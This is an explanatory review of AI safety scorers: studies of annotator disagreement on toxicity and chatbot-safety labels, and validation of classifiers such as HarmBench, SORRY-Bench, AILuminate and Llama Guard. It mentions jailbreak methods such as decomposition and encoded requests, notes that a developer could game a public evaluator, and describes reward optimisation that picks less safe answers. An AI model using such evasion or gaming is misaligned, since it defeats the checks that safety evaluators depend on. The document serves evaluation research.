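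Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two reward models, which grade chatbot answers during training, were mostly consistent with light tails. They also warn that errors are probably not independent of true quality, and without independence even the Gaussian result can fail. If *c* is the covariance between true safety and error, the fraction of a score gain that is real becomes (*v* + *c*) / (*v* + *e* + 2*c*). The covariance is negative if errors tend to inflate the scores of less safe answers more, perhaps because those answers contain more warnings and polite phrases. If the errors' standard deviation is twice that of true safety and the correlation is −0.6, the fraction is about −0.08, so raising the score makes the chosen answers slightly less safe even though no errors are heavy-tailed.

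## Studies of annotators: who disagrees and what a majority vote removes

The corrections above compare a scorer's output with the label people would give, which assumes that each text has a single such label. Researchers who collected many labels for the same texts found that people often disagree, and that the majority label can depend on which annotators they recruit.

### How much people disagree

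*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is one of the most detailed records of people judging a chatbot's safety. In the study, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per conversation. Because these raters all read the same conversations, their disagreements can't come from differences in what they read.

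Each rater answered 16 safety questions, and one "yes" was enough to make that rater's overall verdict unsafe. The questions covered serious harm, political statements and the promotion of brands or celebrities, so an unsafe verdict could reflect very different complaints even before the votes were counted. The researchers later removed 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining verdicts, about 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

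Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for this dataset. If a third of all verdicts were unsafe and nobody answered "unsure", two randomly picked raters would disagree on 44% of conversations by chance, and an alpha of 0.24 would mean that they actually disagree on roughly 34%. Xu and colleagues list all 123 raters, so their figure probably includes the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, and careful raters may agree somewhat more than it suggests.

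Safety experts also labelled each conversation, with one expert proposing a label and a pool of five checking it. Their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe on 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened on 4%. Replacing the crowd's majority with the expert label would therefore raise the share of conversations labelled unsafe by 26 percentage points without any change in the chatbot.

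Online comments produce similar disagreement. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) showed 17,280 people in the United States 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. Five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". All five gave the same rating to only 15% of comments, and Xu and colleagues report an alpha of 0.27.

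The 15% figure exaggerates the disagreement on ordinary comments. Exact agreement is harder on a five-point scale than on a two-point one, and the researchers deliberately picked comments likely to divide raters. Half had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range where raters in a pilot agreed least. But even a unanimous vote can hide disagreement about why a comment is toxic. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose the same set of reasons (insult, threat, profanity and so on) only 0.4% of the time.

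Only half of the survey's participants agreed with Perspective when it rated content 90% likely to be toxic, although according to its documentation, a score of 0.8 means that 8 in 10 people would find a comment toxic.

### Why a vote splits

A three-to-two vote does not show why the annotators disagreed. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) attributes such splits to ambiguous items, unsure annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several right answers. Carelessness and unclear instructions can also produce them. A developer needs to know the cause because each one calls for a different response.

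| Cause | Trace in the labels | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One person answers very fast, always gives the same label, or contradicts earlier answers | Give that person the same items again |
| Ambiguous text | All kinds of people split on the same item | Show more context |
| Unclear instructions | People split on one type of item, such as quotations | Rewrite the rule and relabel |
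| Different values | The same people dissent on many items, even under a clear rule | Ask for their reasons |

Careless rating and sincere belief can produce the same labels. Someone who marks all 350 conversations safe may be clicking through, or may believe that a chatbot's words can't hurt anyone. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who gave every conversation the same label, along with raters who worked suspiciously fast compared with the median of two minutes per conversation. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere beliefs from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

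Annotators who share the same values can still disagree about how to apply the instructions. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) lists cases that its raters found ambiguous: quoting toxic text in order to disagree with it, satire, neutral reporting on war or crime, and rudeness towards a hateful group such as Nazis. Some samples also lacked the context needed to judge them, because text from a language model may have no preceding conversation and no human author. A vote on such a sample could split over both the instructions and the missing context, and it would be impossible to separate the two reasons from the labels alone.

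Kumar and colleagues assigned comments to raters at random, so different groups saw similar material on average. With other traits held equal, the odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. If other participants had a 30% chance of rating a comment toxic, LGBTQ+ participants would have a 41% chance. Religion had the largest effect, with odds 1.84 times as high among people who considered it very important as among those who considered it unimportant. People who had only witnessed toxic content were less likely to rate comments toxic, perhaps because they had become used to such content. Gender made no significant difference.

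These are averages over thousands of comments, and five ratings per comment are too few to show why a particular vote split. Participants also reported their experiences of abuse after the rating task, so the task may have influenced those reports.

### Whom the majority label fits badly

In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) directly measured how far majority labels leave some people out, which was already a familiar concern. For eight labelling tasks from three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions, they calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels on the same items.

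In most tasks, annotators differed in how well they matched the majority. If dissent were random, most would have matched it about equally well. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had very low agreement with the majority label. Each annotator's own vote presumably counted towards the majority, which would make agreement look higher than if they were compared only with other people's votes.

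The sentiment dataset also included annotators' race, gender and political affiliation. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap, which later papers on hate speech cite, comes from judgements of whether tweets were positive or negative, not whether they were harmful. It is also small, at about a fifth of the standard deviation within either group. The stronger result is the wide variation between individuals, which a dataset with only majority labels hides. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore urged developers to release each annotator's labels and, where they can do so responsibly, background information.

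### Inferring each annotator's rules

Newer research tries to work out what the dissenters were objecting to. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (May 2026) used annotators' labels to reconstruct the unwritten rules that annotators apply when judging safety. This avoids asking annotators for their reasons, which is expensive and can produce explanations invented after the fact.

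The researchers first use language models to list concepts relevant to safety, such as a mention of a weapon or a chatbot changing the subject. Software then marks which of these concepts are present in each text, without judging whether they are harmful. Finally, an algorithm looks for a short set of rules that reproduces one annotator's labels. The rules take the form "unsafe if A and B are present, or if C and D are present", and any text that matches no rule counts as safe. Since all annotators' rules use the same concepts, the researchers can list the rules that one person follows and another does not.

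They tested the method mainly on language models acting as annotators. When they told one model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, the inferred rules reflected the difference. On texts held back from training, the rules correctly predicted 71% to 83% of verdicts across five models. But they identified only 47% to 78% of the texts the annotator had called unsafe, which matter most here. The researchers also edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that had triggered a rule. The annotator's new verdict matched the prediction in most cases, though some edits only added a disclaimer.

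Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to the 350 chatbot conversations and compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot answered safely. The researchers classify this as misreading the task, since raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts called such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly settle either case.

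Some of these apparent misreadings may have come from unclear instructions. Aroyo and colleagues describe several of their questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, but the screen highlighted the last reply as the thing to rate. A rater who judged the whole exchange may have been following the wording of the question.

The researchers also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered this redirection unsafe, while raters from Generation X and older were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters called this unsafe, perhaps because they took it as medical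 advice, while raters with a high school education or less called it safe.

Most groups also called some conversations unsafe that the overall majority called safe, and these groups had distinctive rules that identified some of those conversations. A scorer trained on the overall majority's labels would learn to rate those conversations as safe. Distinctive rules explained the fewest disagreements for women, White raters, Generation Z and people with a college degree. These were the largest groups in their categories, so the overall majority's labels resembled theirs.

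These findings have several limitations. The rules depend on concepts that language models chose and detected, and 350 conversations are few for fitting rules to one person. The analysis appears to include all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so some apparent policies may reflect careless clicking. Oesterling and colleagues claim no causal link between identity and judgement. They also note that the method shows what people disagree on but not why, so a rule that only Millennials follow could reflect their values, their estimate of the risk or their experience.

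### What the tested remedies recover

Soft labels, the simplest remedy, recover how many people dissented but not who.

Some researchers therefore predict individual labels. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition with two tasks, predicting the spread of labels on an item and predicting the label a particular annotator would choose. A system that predicts every annotator's label can also calculate the spread. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, gave a large language model examples in its prompt and combined its predictions for individual annotators into soft labels, which were competitive with other approaches.

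A compact scorer can predict each annotator's label separately, with one output per annotator. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested this in *Dealing with Disagreements* on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech. A shared network reads the post, and 18 small output layers each predict one person's label. The idea is that each annotator may be fairly consistent, unlike majority labels from changing panels.

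Taking the majority of the 18 predictions gave an F1 of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority labels. The gain came from precision, which rose from 50% to 59%, while recall fell from 69% to 60%. In a safety benchmark, the lower recall would mean missing 40% of hateful posts instead of 31%, so the higher F1 is not clearly an improvement.

The more useful gain was that disagreement among the 18 predictions could warn of errors. When the predictions disagreed, the human annotators usually had too. The average variance among the predictions was 0.17 when the model's verdict was wrong and 0.05 when it was right, out of a maximum of 0.25. A developer could send the disputed posts to human reviewers, although this would miss a few errors that had almost no variance. The method added less than two minutes to a training run of about twenty.

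The method needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. In a second experiment, on emotions, the method beat training on majority votes for only two of six emotions when it included all 82 annotators. When it included only the 53 people with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat majority training for four of the six, though the ranges of results still largely overlapped. Kumar and colleagues' participants rated about 20 comments each, far too few to train a separate output layer for each person.

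Xu and colleagues try to address this by sharing information among similar people. Their model contains several small subnetworks, called experts, and chooses two or three of them for each prediction based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. On Kumar and colleagues' comments, it predicted individual ratings better than every rival model in every demographic group. On the chatbot-safety conversations, which are the more relevant test for scoring chatbots, it did worse than a fine-tuned Llama model. Xu and colleagues suggest that choosing experts by demographics helps little when demographics have little influence on the ratings.

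Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, ask whether the group that a statement targets finds it offensive. They argue that its members are the most affected and usually know most about the harm. One part of their system predicts which group a text targets, and another predicts how members of that group would rate it, using the members' demographics and answers to survey questions about online content.

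On Kumar and colleagues' data, this reduced the average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating from 0.76 to 0.59 points on a five-point scale. The system also predicts how much members of the group would disagree among themselves, rather than assuming they share one opinion, and the error in that prediction fell from 1.69 to 1.22. It can still misidentify the targeted groups. In a hand-checked sample of 100 texts, it named exactly the right groups 58% of the time and at least partly the right ones 81% of the time.

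### How much demographics explain

There is good evidence that knowing annotators' backgrounds often doesn't help to predict their verdicts, although much of this work assumes that it does. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including the chatbot-safety conversations. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people the model had already seen in training. Adding an arbitrary ID number for each annotator instead improved them much more, and adding both was no better than the ID alone.

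For new annotators, adding demographics gave almost no improvement over using the text alone. Further analysis suggested that this was because demographics had helped in training mainly with people whose combination of traits was unique. The model had used a description such as "a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree" to identify one person and learn that person's habits.

The same thing may have happened in Fleisig and colleagues' study. Demographics or survey answers alone reduced the error on individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.79. Using both reduced it to 0.69, but the combination came close to identifying people, since fewer than 9% of the combined profiles belonged to more than one annotator. The researchers split their data by comment, so many of the test annotators had probably also appeared in training. However, adding explicit ID numbers made the predictions worse,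 which is evidence against this explanation.

Other results suggest that disagreement depends more on the individual than on the demographic group. Kumar and colleagues adjusted the threshold on Perspective's score instead of retraining a model. Setting a separate threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for setting one for each demographic group. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), on harmful social media posts about US elections, found that demographics had detectable but generally small effects on labels. The strongest association was between political ideology and the label "speculation", with a Cramér's V of 0.27 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1.

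Even so, a majority label may not be representative. If dissent follows individual experience, a panel with the right mix of ages and races can still leave out the people who would object. Averages over a whole dataset can also hide strong demographic effects on a few texts. If a group differs from everyone else by 40 percentage points on one text in twenty and agrees on the rest, the average difference is only two points. Orlikowski and colleagues note that effects seem strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, such as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments.

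### Mistaken dissent and the need for a verdict

Minority votes can be mistakes, which is a serious problem on small panels. If each of five raters accidentally picks the wrong label 5% of the time, about 23% of plainly safe texts will get at least one harmful vote, so one dissenter in five is weak evidence of a real objection. With 104 raters, the same error rate produces about five mistaken votes per text, so 20 votes for harmful would be very hard to explain as accidents.

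Adding raters does not help when many people make the same mistake. If a fifth of the panel judges the user's words instead of the chatbot's, a soft label of 0.2 will look like a stable minority view at any panel size. Majority voting would remove this error, along with any genuine objection that a fifth of people share. Some developers go further and drop disputed items from the training data.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the model flags anything any group considers harmful. Their rules can only mark a text as unsafe, never as safe, so adding a rule cannot reduce the number of flags. This protects groups that the majority overlooks, but it also adds every group's mistakes.

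Benchmark designers still have to decide which answers count as harmful, but they can do so after training and report results under more than one rule. Suppose most people object to 60 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers, and between 20% and 50% of people object to another 90. The harmful rate is 6% if an answer counts as harmful when a majority object, and 15% if it counts when at least a fifth object. If the next version lowers the first rate to 4% but leaves the second at 15%, it may have turned widely condemned answers into disputed ones. A developer with only majority labels would see the drop to 4% but not that the second rate had stayed the same.

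Choosing the rule also means choosing whose objections count. Fleisig and colleagues' answer works for insults aimed at a recognisable group. It is harder to apply to the earlier example of a chatbot explaining how to read a partner's messages. The people with the most relevant experience there are those whose partners have spied on them, and age, gender and ethnicity would not identify them.

### Perspective's definition and its instructions

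All these remedies start from the annotations, so they can't correct a difference between the question annotators answered and the definition users read. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in Perspective, the toxicity scorer that researchers have used most. Its public definition says a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but under the rating instructions either condition was enough.

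*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identity affects toxicity labels, uses a rating template with the same wording. It describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". The word "otherwise" may imply that rude comments normally make people leave. Under either reading, a rater can mark a comment toxic for rudeness without considering whether anyone would leave. A rater can also mark a polite comment toxic because it would make people leave.

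The difference matters because a comment's rudeness doesn't reliably predict whether it will drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence of this, including an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Some readers leave when a discussion turns nasty, but others stay to watch or join in.

Suppose that 150 of 1,000 comments are rude, 80 are likely to make people leave, and 50 are both. Under the public definition, 5% of the comments are toxic, but under the annotators' instructions, 18% are. A scorer that reproduced the annotators' labels perfectly would report 18%, even if the annotators had agreed on every comment.

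## Validation studies: how closely small scorers match held-out labels

Validation studies measure how closely a scorer reproduces annotators' answers by comparing its verdicts with labels held back from training. Small scorers do very well on this test, often matching prompted judges many times their size. A scorer may match the labels closely even if the annotators answered a slightly different question from the one readers have in mind.

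### The best results

The HarmBench classifier is an early and widely used example. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wanted a single way to count successful attacks because earlier papers had used at least nine. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to classify whether an answer carries out a given harmful request, and its labels matched human labels on 93.2% of a validation set of 600 answers. They chose a small open model partly because a company can change or withdraw a closed one without warning.

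The classifier also did well on three tests that crude evaluators tend to fail. When a chatbot began with a refusal and then complied anyway, the classifier was right 96% of the time, compared with 51% for the original Llama Guard and 89% for a GPT-4 prompt from earlier work. It was right 98% of the time on random harmless paragraphs and 93% on harmful answers to a different request.

*SORRY-Bench* (2024) makes the strongest case for training a small model. The benchmark tests whether chatbots refuse 440 unsafe instructions. Six of its authors labelled 7,040 answers, 16 per instruction, as fulfilling or refusing the request. Half the answers were to reworded, translated or encoded versions of the instructions. The researchers trained evaluators on 2,640 of the labels and tested them on the other 4,400.

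| Evaluator | Kappa with human labels | Time to grade one chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.79 | 260 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, prompted | 0.54 | 18 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 11 seconds |
| BERT (an encoder), fine-tuned | 0.75 | 4 seconds |
| HarmBench classifier, as released | 0.53 | 16 seconds |
| Llama Guard 2, as released | 0.39 | 13 seconds |
| Keyword matching | 0.37 | about 0 seconds |

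Fine-tuning raised the same Mistral model's score from 0.54 to 0.81, slightly above GPT-4o's, and the model was more than twenty times as fast as GPT-4o. Labelling was also quick, since 2,640 labels take 22 hours at thirty seconds each. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) trained a small classifier on only 300 pairs. The classifier scored higher than every other method tested, including the HarmBench classifier, though this was on the paper's own benchmark.

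The training and test answers in *SORRY-Bench* respond to the same 440 instructions. For each instruction, the fine-tuned models were trained on six labelled answers and tested on ten more, so a model could learn what compliance with that request looks like. This is useful for a benchmark that will give every future chatbot the same instructions, but the 0.81 doesn't measure how the scorer would handle requests that weren't in its training data.

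### The same scorers on other people's labels

Scorers usually do worse on labels that their developers didn't collect. The HarmBench classifier agreed with 93.2% of its developers' labels, but with only 78.3% of the human labels in *JailbreakBench* (2024). Llama Guard 2 agreed with 87.7% of the JailbreakBench labels, but did much worse than the HarmBench classifier on the SORRY-Bench labels.

Some of this comes from differing definitions. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as harmful if the chatbot clearly tried to do what the user asked, even if, for example, the malware it wrote would not run. SORRY-Bench requires substantial content that directly assists with the request. A scorer that had learned the first rule perfectly would still be marked wrong on some answers under the second.

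*Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test. Its dataset, HAJailBench, contains 11,100 human-labelled answers from eleven chatbot configurations to 100 harmful requests. The researchers made these requests either directly or through one of eleven attacks. Prompted GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.76 with the human labels. ShieldGemma reached 0.35 with 9 billion parameters and 0.05 with 2 billion. Llama Guard 3 cost about 1% as much per answer as GPT-4o, but its kappa was −0.006, no better than chance.

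The best cheap alternative in this study was a group of prompted judges. Lin and colleagues prompted one copy of Qwen3-14B to argue that an answer was harmful, a second to defend it and a third to decide. The group scored 0.73, compared with 0.57 for the same model without the debate, at 46% of GPT-4o's cost.

The labelling procedure may have favoured GPT-4o a little. People assigned every label, but an answer got a second human review only if the first person's score, GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's were more than two points apart on a ten-point scale. The reviewers did not see the models' scores, but they were still more likely to correct a human mistake if GPT-4o's score differed from it than if GPT-4o had made the same mistake.

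Small scorers also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests chatbots that consult documents before answering, applied Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard to the same answers. They flagged similar shares (14%, 17% and 20%) but partly different answers, with pairwise kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66.

### What lies behind HarmBench's 93%

The HarmBench classifier was trained on labels from GPT-4, a form of *distillation*, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's outputs. Mazeika and colleagues first adjusted GPT-4's prompts until its verdicts closely matched the human labels on the 600 validation answers. They then generated 10,000 to 15,000 new answers, kept those on which GPT-4 and the current Llama classifier disagreed, and retrained Llama on all the disagreements collected so far. They repeated the generation and retraining 15 times, and accuracy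 on the 600 answers rose steadily.

The 600 answers had therefore guided both GPT-4's prompts and the classifier's development before they were used to calculate the 93.2%. The figure is probably somewhat higher than a fresh set of answers would have given. Any mistake that GPT-4 made consistently would also have entered the training data as a correct label.

The researchers used the classifier's own verdicts to choose the 600 answers, apparently taking one flagged answer and one passed answer for each request. A balanced sample avoids using most of the human effort on obvious refusals, but agreement on it can differ from agreement in normal use.

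*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a similar sample and gives enough detail to calculate the effect. People labelled 100 answers that a prompted judge had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. The judge's labels matched theirs on 93% of the answers, but 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers that it had passed. If those 100 passed answers were typical, 13% of the answers the judge passes are harmful. In a test where it flags 10% of answers and passes 90%, the true harm rate would be 0.10 × 99% + 0.90 × 13% = 21.6%, more than twice the reported 10%. The paper describes its reported rates as mild underestimates.

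HarmBench includes a second classifier, built on Mistral 7B, to give researchers feedback while they develop attacks. Mazeika and colleagues report 41 errors for the main classifier and 51 for the second, with 26 in common. If the errors were unrelated, only three or four would coincide. (They also give the second classifier's agreement as 88.6%, which would mean 68 errors in 600 answers.) They conclude that the classifiers are distinct enough for the main one to remain a valid test of attacks developed with the second, though the second was trained on half of the main one's data, so shared errors are not surprising.

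### AILuminate's ensemble

AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. Its evaluator combines verdicts from fine-tuned scorers and prompted general-purpose models. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that this avoids relying on one company's model, which might favour that company's chatbots. Three people rated each answer in the fine-tuning data, and the majority decided its label. People also check a small share of the evaluator's verdicts.

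Ghosh and colleagues argue that an evaluator for one benchmark is easier to train than a general one because its developers know every prompt in advance, though they acknowledge that it is much less useful elsewhere. They keep the component models and the rule for combining them secret, since a developer could otherwise use the ensemble as a filter and get a perfect grade for an imperfect chatbot. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from testing the evaluator.

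The designers tuned the ensemble to miss as little harm as possible and accepted a high false positive rate. They identify evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty they observed, and the resulting error band can cover several grades. Most grades depend on the ratio between a chatbot's measured harm rate and that of a reference system. Ghosh and colleagues argue that using this ratio substantially reduces the bias, because the same evaluator scores both systems.

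But false positives also pull the ratio towards 1. Suppose the ensemble catches 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones. If the reference system gives harmful answers 1% of the time and a new chatbot 3% of the time, their measured rates are 3.9% and 5.8%. The measured ratio is just under 1.5, which earns the grade Good, although the true ratio of 3 would earn Poor. No chatbot could earn Excellent with this evaluator, because that grade requires a measured rate of 0.1% or less, and even a chatbot that gave no harmful answers would have a measured rate of 3%.

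### Training on the verdicts of seven judges

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested whether encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters could replace much larger judges. Models did all the annotation in place of humans. The team collected 563,216 prompt-answer pairs by sending 9,968 prompts from 14 datasets to 16 chatbots. Some prompts made their request directly. Others built up to it gradually, hid it in a story or professional scenario, or used *decomposition*, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking questions and then asks the chatbot to combine the answers.

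Seven automated judges labelled every answer, and the majority verdict became the training label. Two were Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4. The other five were prompted models, most of which used methods from published benchmarks, including SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

The judges agreed very little. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.23, about the same as the alpha of 0.24 among the people who rated the DICES chatbot conversations. It was only about 0.10 on decomposition attacks. The judge based on StrongREJECT, another benchmark, and a judge using Anthropic's Claude had a kappa of 0.03.

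Jeon and colleagues then made a cleaner training set by keeping only the answers that either no judge or at least five judges had called harmful. This removed 45.4% of the data and raised kappa to 0.80.

The increase is weak evidence that the remaining labels are better, because selecting rows on which judges agree raises kappa even if the judges are unreliable. Suppose seven judges each call 20% of answers harmful at random, without reading them. Their kappa is zero, but after the same filtering it would be about 0.68. Almost all the surviving rows would be ones that every judge called safe by chance, and the few with five or more harmful verdicts would look like agreement that those answers were harmful.

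To avoid overlap, the researchers kept all answers to the same question on one side of each split between training and validation data, and based the final test on two benchmarks they had not used in training, JailbreakBench and AILuminate. They put 1,400 prompts from these benchmarks to four newer chatbots and obtained 42,899 answers.

But they did not label these answers. According to the paper, each answer took its prompt's label, so a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a bomb would count as harmful, and a scorer that correctly passed the refusal would be marked wrong. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared prompt labels with two people's judgements of the answers. On 1,050 audited pairs, the prompt's label matched one person's judgement 61% of the time and the other's 57%, with kappas of 0.24 and 0.17. Most of the mismatches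 were safe answers to malicious prompts.

Here are the main results from Jeon and colleagues:

| Judge | F1 | Precision | Recall | Share of answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate prompt | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 5.1% |
| SORRY-Bench prompt | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 7.3% |
| Encoder, 150 million | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 4.8% |
| Encoder, 400 million | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 3.5% |
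| Claude prompt | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 25.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 9.1% |

These numbers are inconsistent with the prompt labels. Multiplying precision by the share flagged gives the share of all answers that the judge correctly flagged, and dividing that by recall gives the share that the answer key counts as harmful. For the larger encoder, this is 0.304 × 13.4% / 0.854 = 4.8%, and the other rows give similar results. All of the AILuminate prompts and half of the JailbreakBench prompts are hazardous, so prompt labels would make about 93% of the answers harmful. The Claude judge flagged a quarter of all answers, so it could then have caught at most 27% of the harmful ones, but its recall in the table is 99%.

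The results must have been scored against some other answer key, which the paper does not describe. It was plausibly the majority verdict of the seven judges. If so, each judge was graded partly against its own verdicts, and the encoders were graded on how well they matched the panel that supplied their training labels. Neither that key nor the prompt labels could measure how well an encoder recognises answers that people would call harmful.

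On a subset of the test where the judges largely agreed, the smaller encoder's F1 was at least 0.80 and the larger one's at least 0.85. Jeon and colleagues conclude that noisy labels, rather than the encoders' design, are a main limit on performance. But removing hard answers would produce the same improvement. All seven judges have a precision of exactly 1 on this subset because of how the researchers selected the rows, according to a note under the table.

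The speed measurements don't depend on the labels. On the same machine with eight graphics chips, the smaller encoder processed up to 245 answers a second and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 processed 1.3. At the machine's rental price of about $22 an hour, scoring a million answers would cost about $25 with the encoder and $4,700 with Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4's speed hardly changed when it received many answers at once, so better software might narrow the gap.

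### Shrinking the scorer further

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, wanted scorers that would run on an ordinary processor without graphics chips. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 user prompts, with no chatbot answers, and trained much smaller models to reproduce its labels. They then tested all the models on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts.

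| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked | Median time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms (compressed version) |
| DistilBERT (an encoder) | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

Shrinking the model mainly increased false positives. A 22-million-parameter encoder wrongly blocked 20.7% of the harmless prompts, many of which the researchers had chosen because they resembled harmful ones. A simple model based on the frequency of words and letter sequences blocked 25.2%. But on the main set of harmful prompts, it identified the type of harm about as well as the neural networks trained on the same labels, apparently because vocabulary alone was enough to recognise many of the prompts.

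Qwen's lower false positive rate is weak evidence that it handles harmless prompts better than its teacher. Qwen wrongly flagged 23 harmless prompts and its teacher flagged 29, a difference well within the margin of error. The harmless test prompts also came from the same collections as some of the training data, so Qwen had been trained on similar material.

Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes. The teacher, Llama Guard 3, had labelled as safe about 240 prompts from two collections that contain only harmful requests. da Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected or removed these, but they could identify the errors only because they knew where the prompts came from. In the final test, the teacher missed about a quarter of the harmful prompts, and the models in the table missed a similar share. Recall on harmful advice was only about 14%, which the researchers attribute to an unclear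 category rather than to the models' small size. The researchers converted the source datasets' own categories into test labels and did not check the converted labels against human judgement.

Another way to save computation is to reuse what the chatbot has already computed. The chatbot computes an internal representation of each token (a word or part of a word) in a prompt, and a very small classifier can use these representations as its input. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) compared how well such classifiers and separate models detect requests for help with biological weapons.

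Retraining only the chatbot's last layer as a classifier worked about as well as a separate model that would add 25% to the chatbot's computation. A *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, needed even less computation than the retrained layer. When the researchers applied the probe to each token and took the highest running average, it performed somewhat better than a separate model that would add 2% to the chatbot's computation, while adding almost none itself.

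Averaging the representations over the whole prompt performed much worse, falling below the smallest separate model, which had a compute overhead of 0.6%. The researchers attribute the problem to long prompts. A dangerous passage of 20 tokens contributes only 1% of the average in a 2,000-token prompt, so harmless text can outweigh it. The running average responds to the passage wherever it appears. A test made up mostly of short prompts would largely hide this weakness.

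The study also found that classifiers with a few retrained layers did far better than much smaller models on unfamiliar attacks and disguises, probably because they could draw on the large model's representations. On held-out data like the training set, they looked no better than the smaller models, so anyone choosing a classifier by the usual validation loss would have rejected one of the best designs.

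These results cover one kind of harm, and Claude models generated all the training prompts. Part of the test used 2,500 prompts that people had written to attack other Claude models. Another classifier had labeled the answers to all of these prompts harmful, so the test left out attacks that fooled that classifier. The attackers also had no chance to adapt to the new classifiers, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse against attackers who adapt.

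### Easy answers and the few that matter

Many test answers are easy to classify. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that on HarmBench's human-labelled answers, checking whether an answer opens with a refusal phrase gives an F1 of 0.74. Since 45% of those answers are harmful, flagging every answer as harmful would give an F1 of 0.62.

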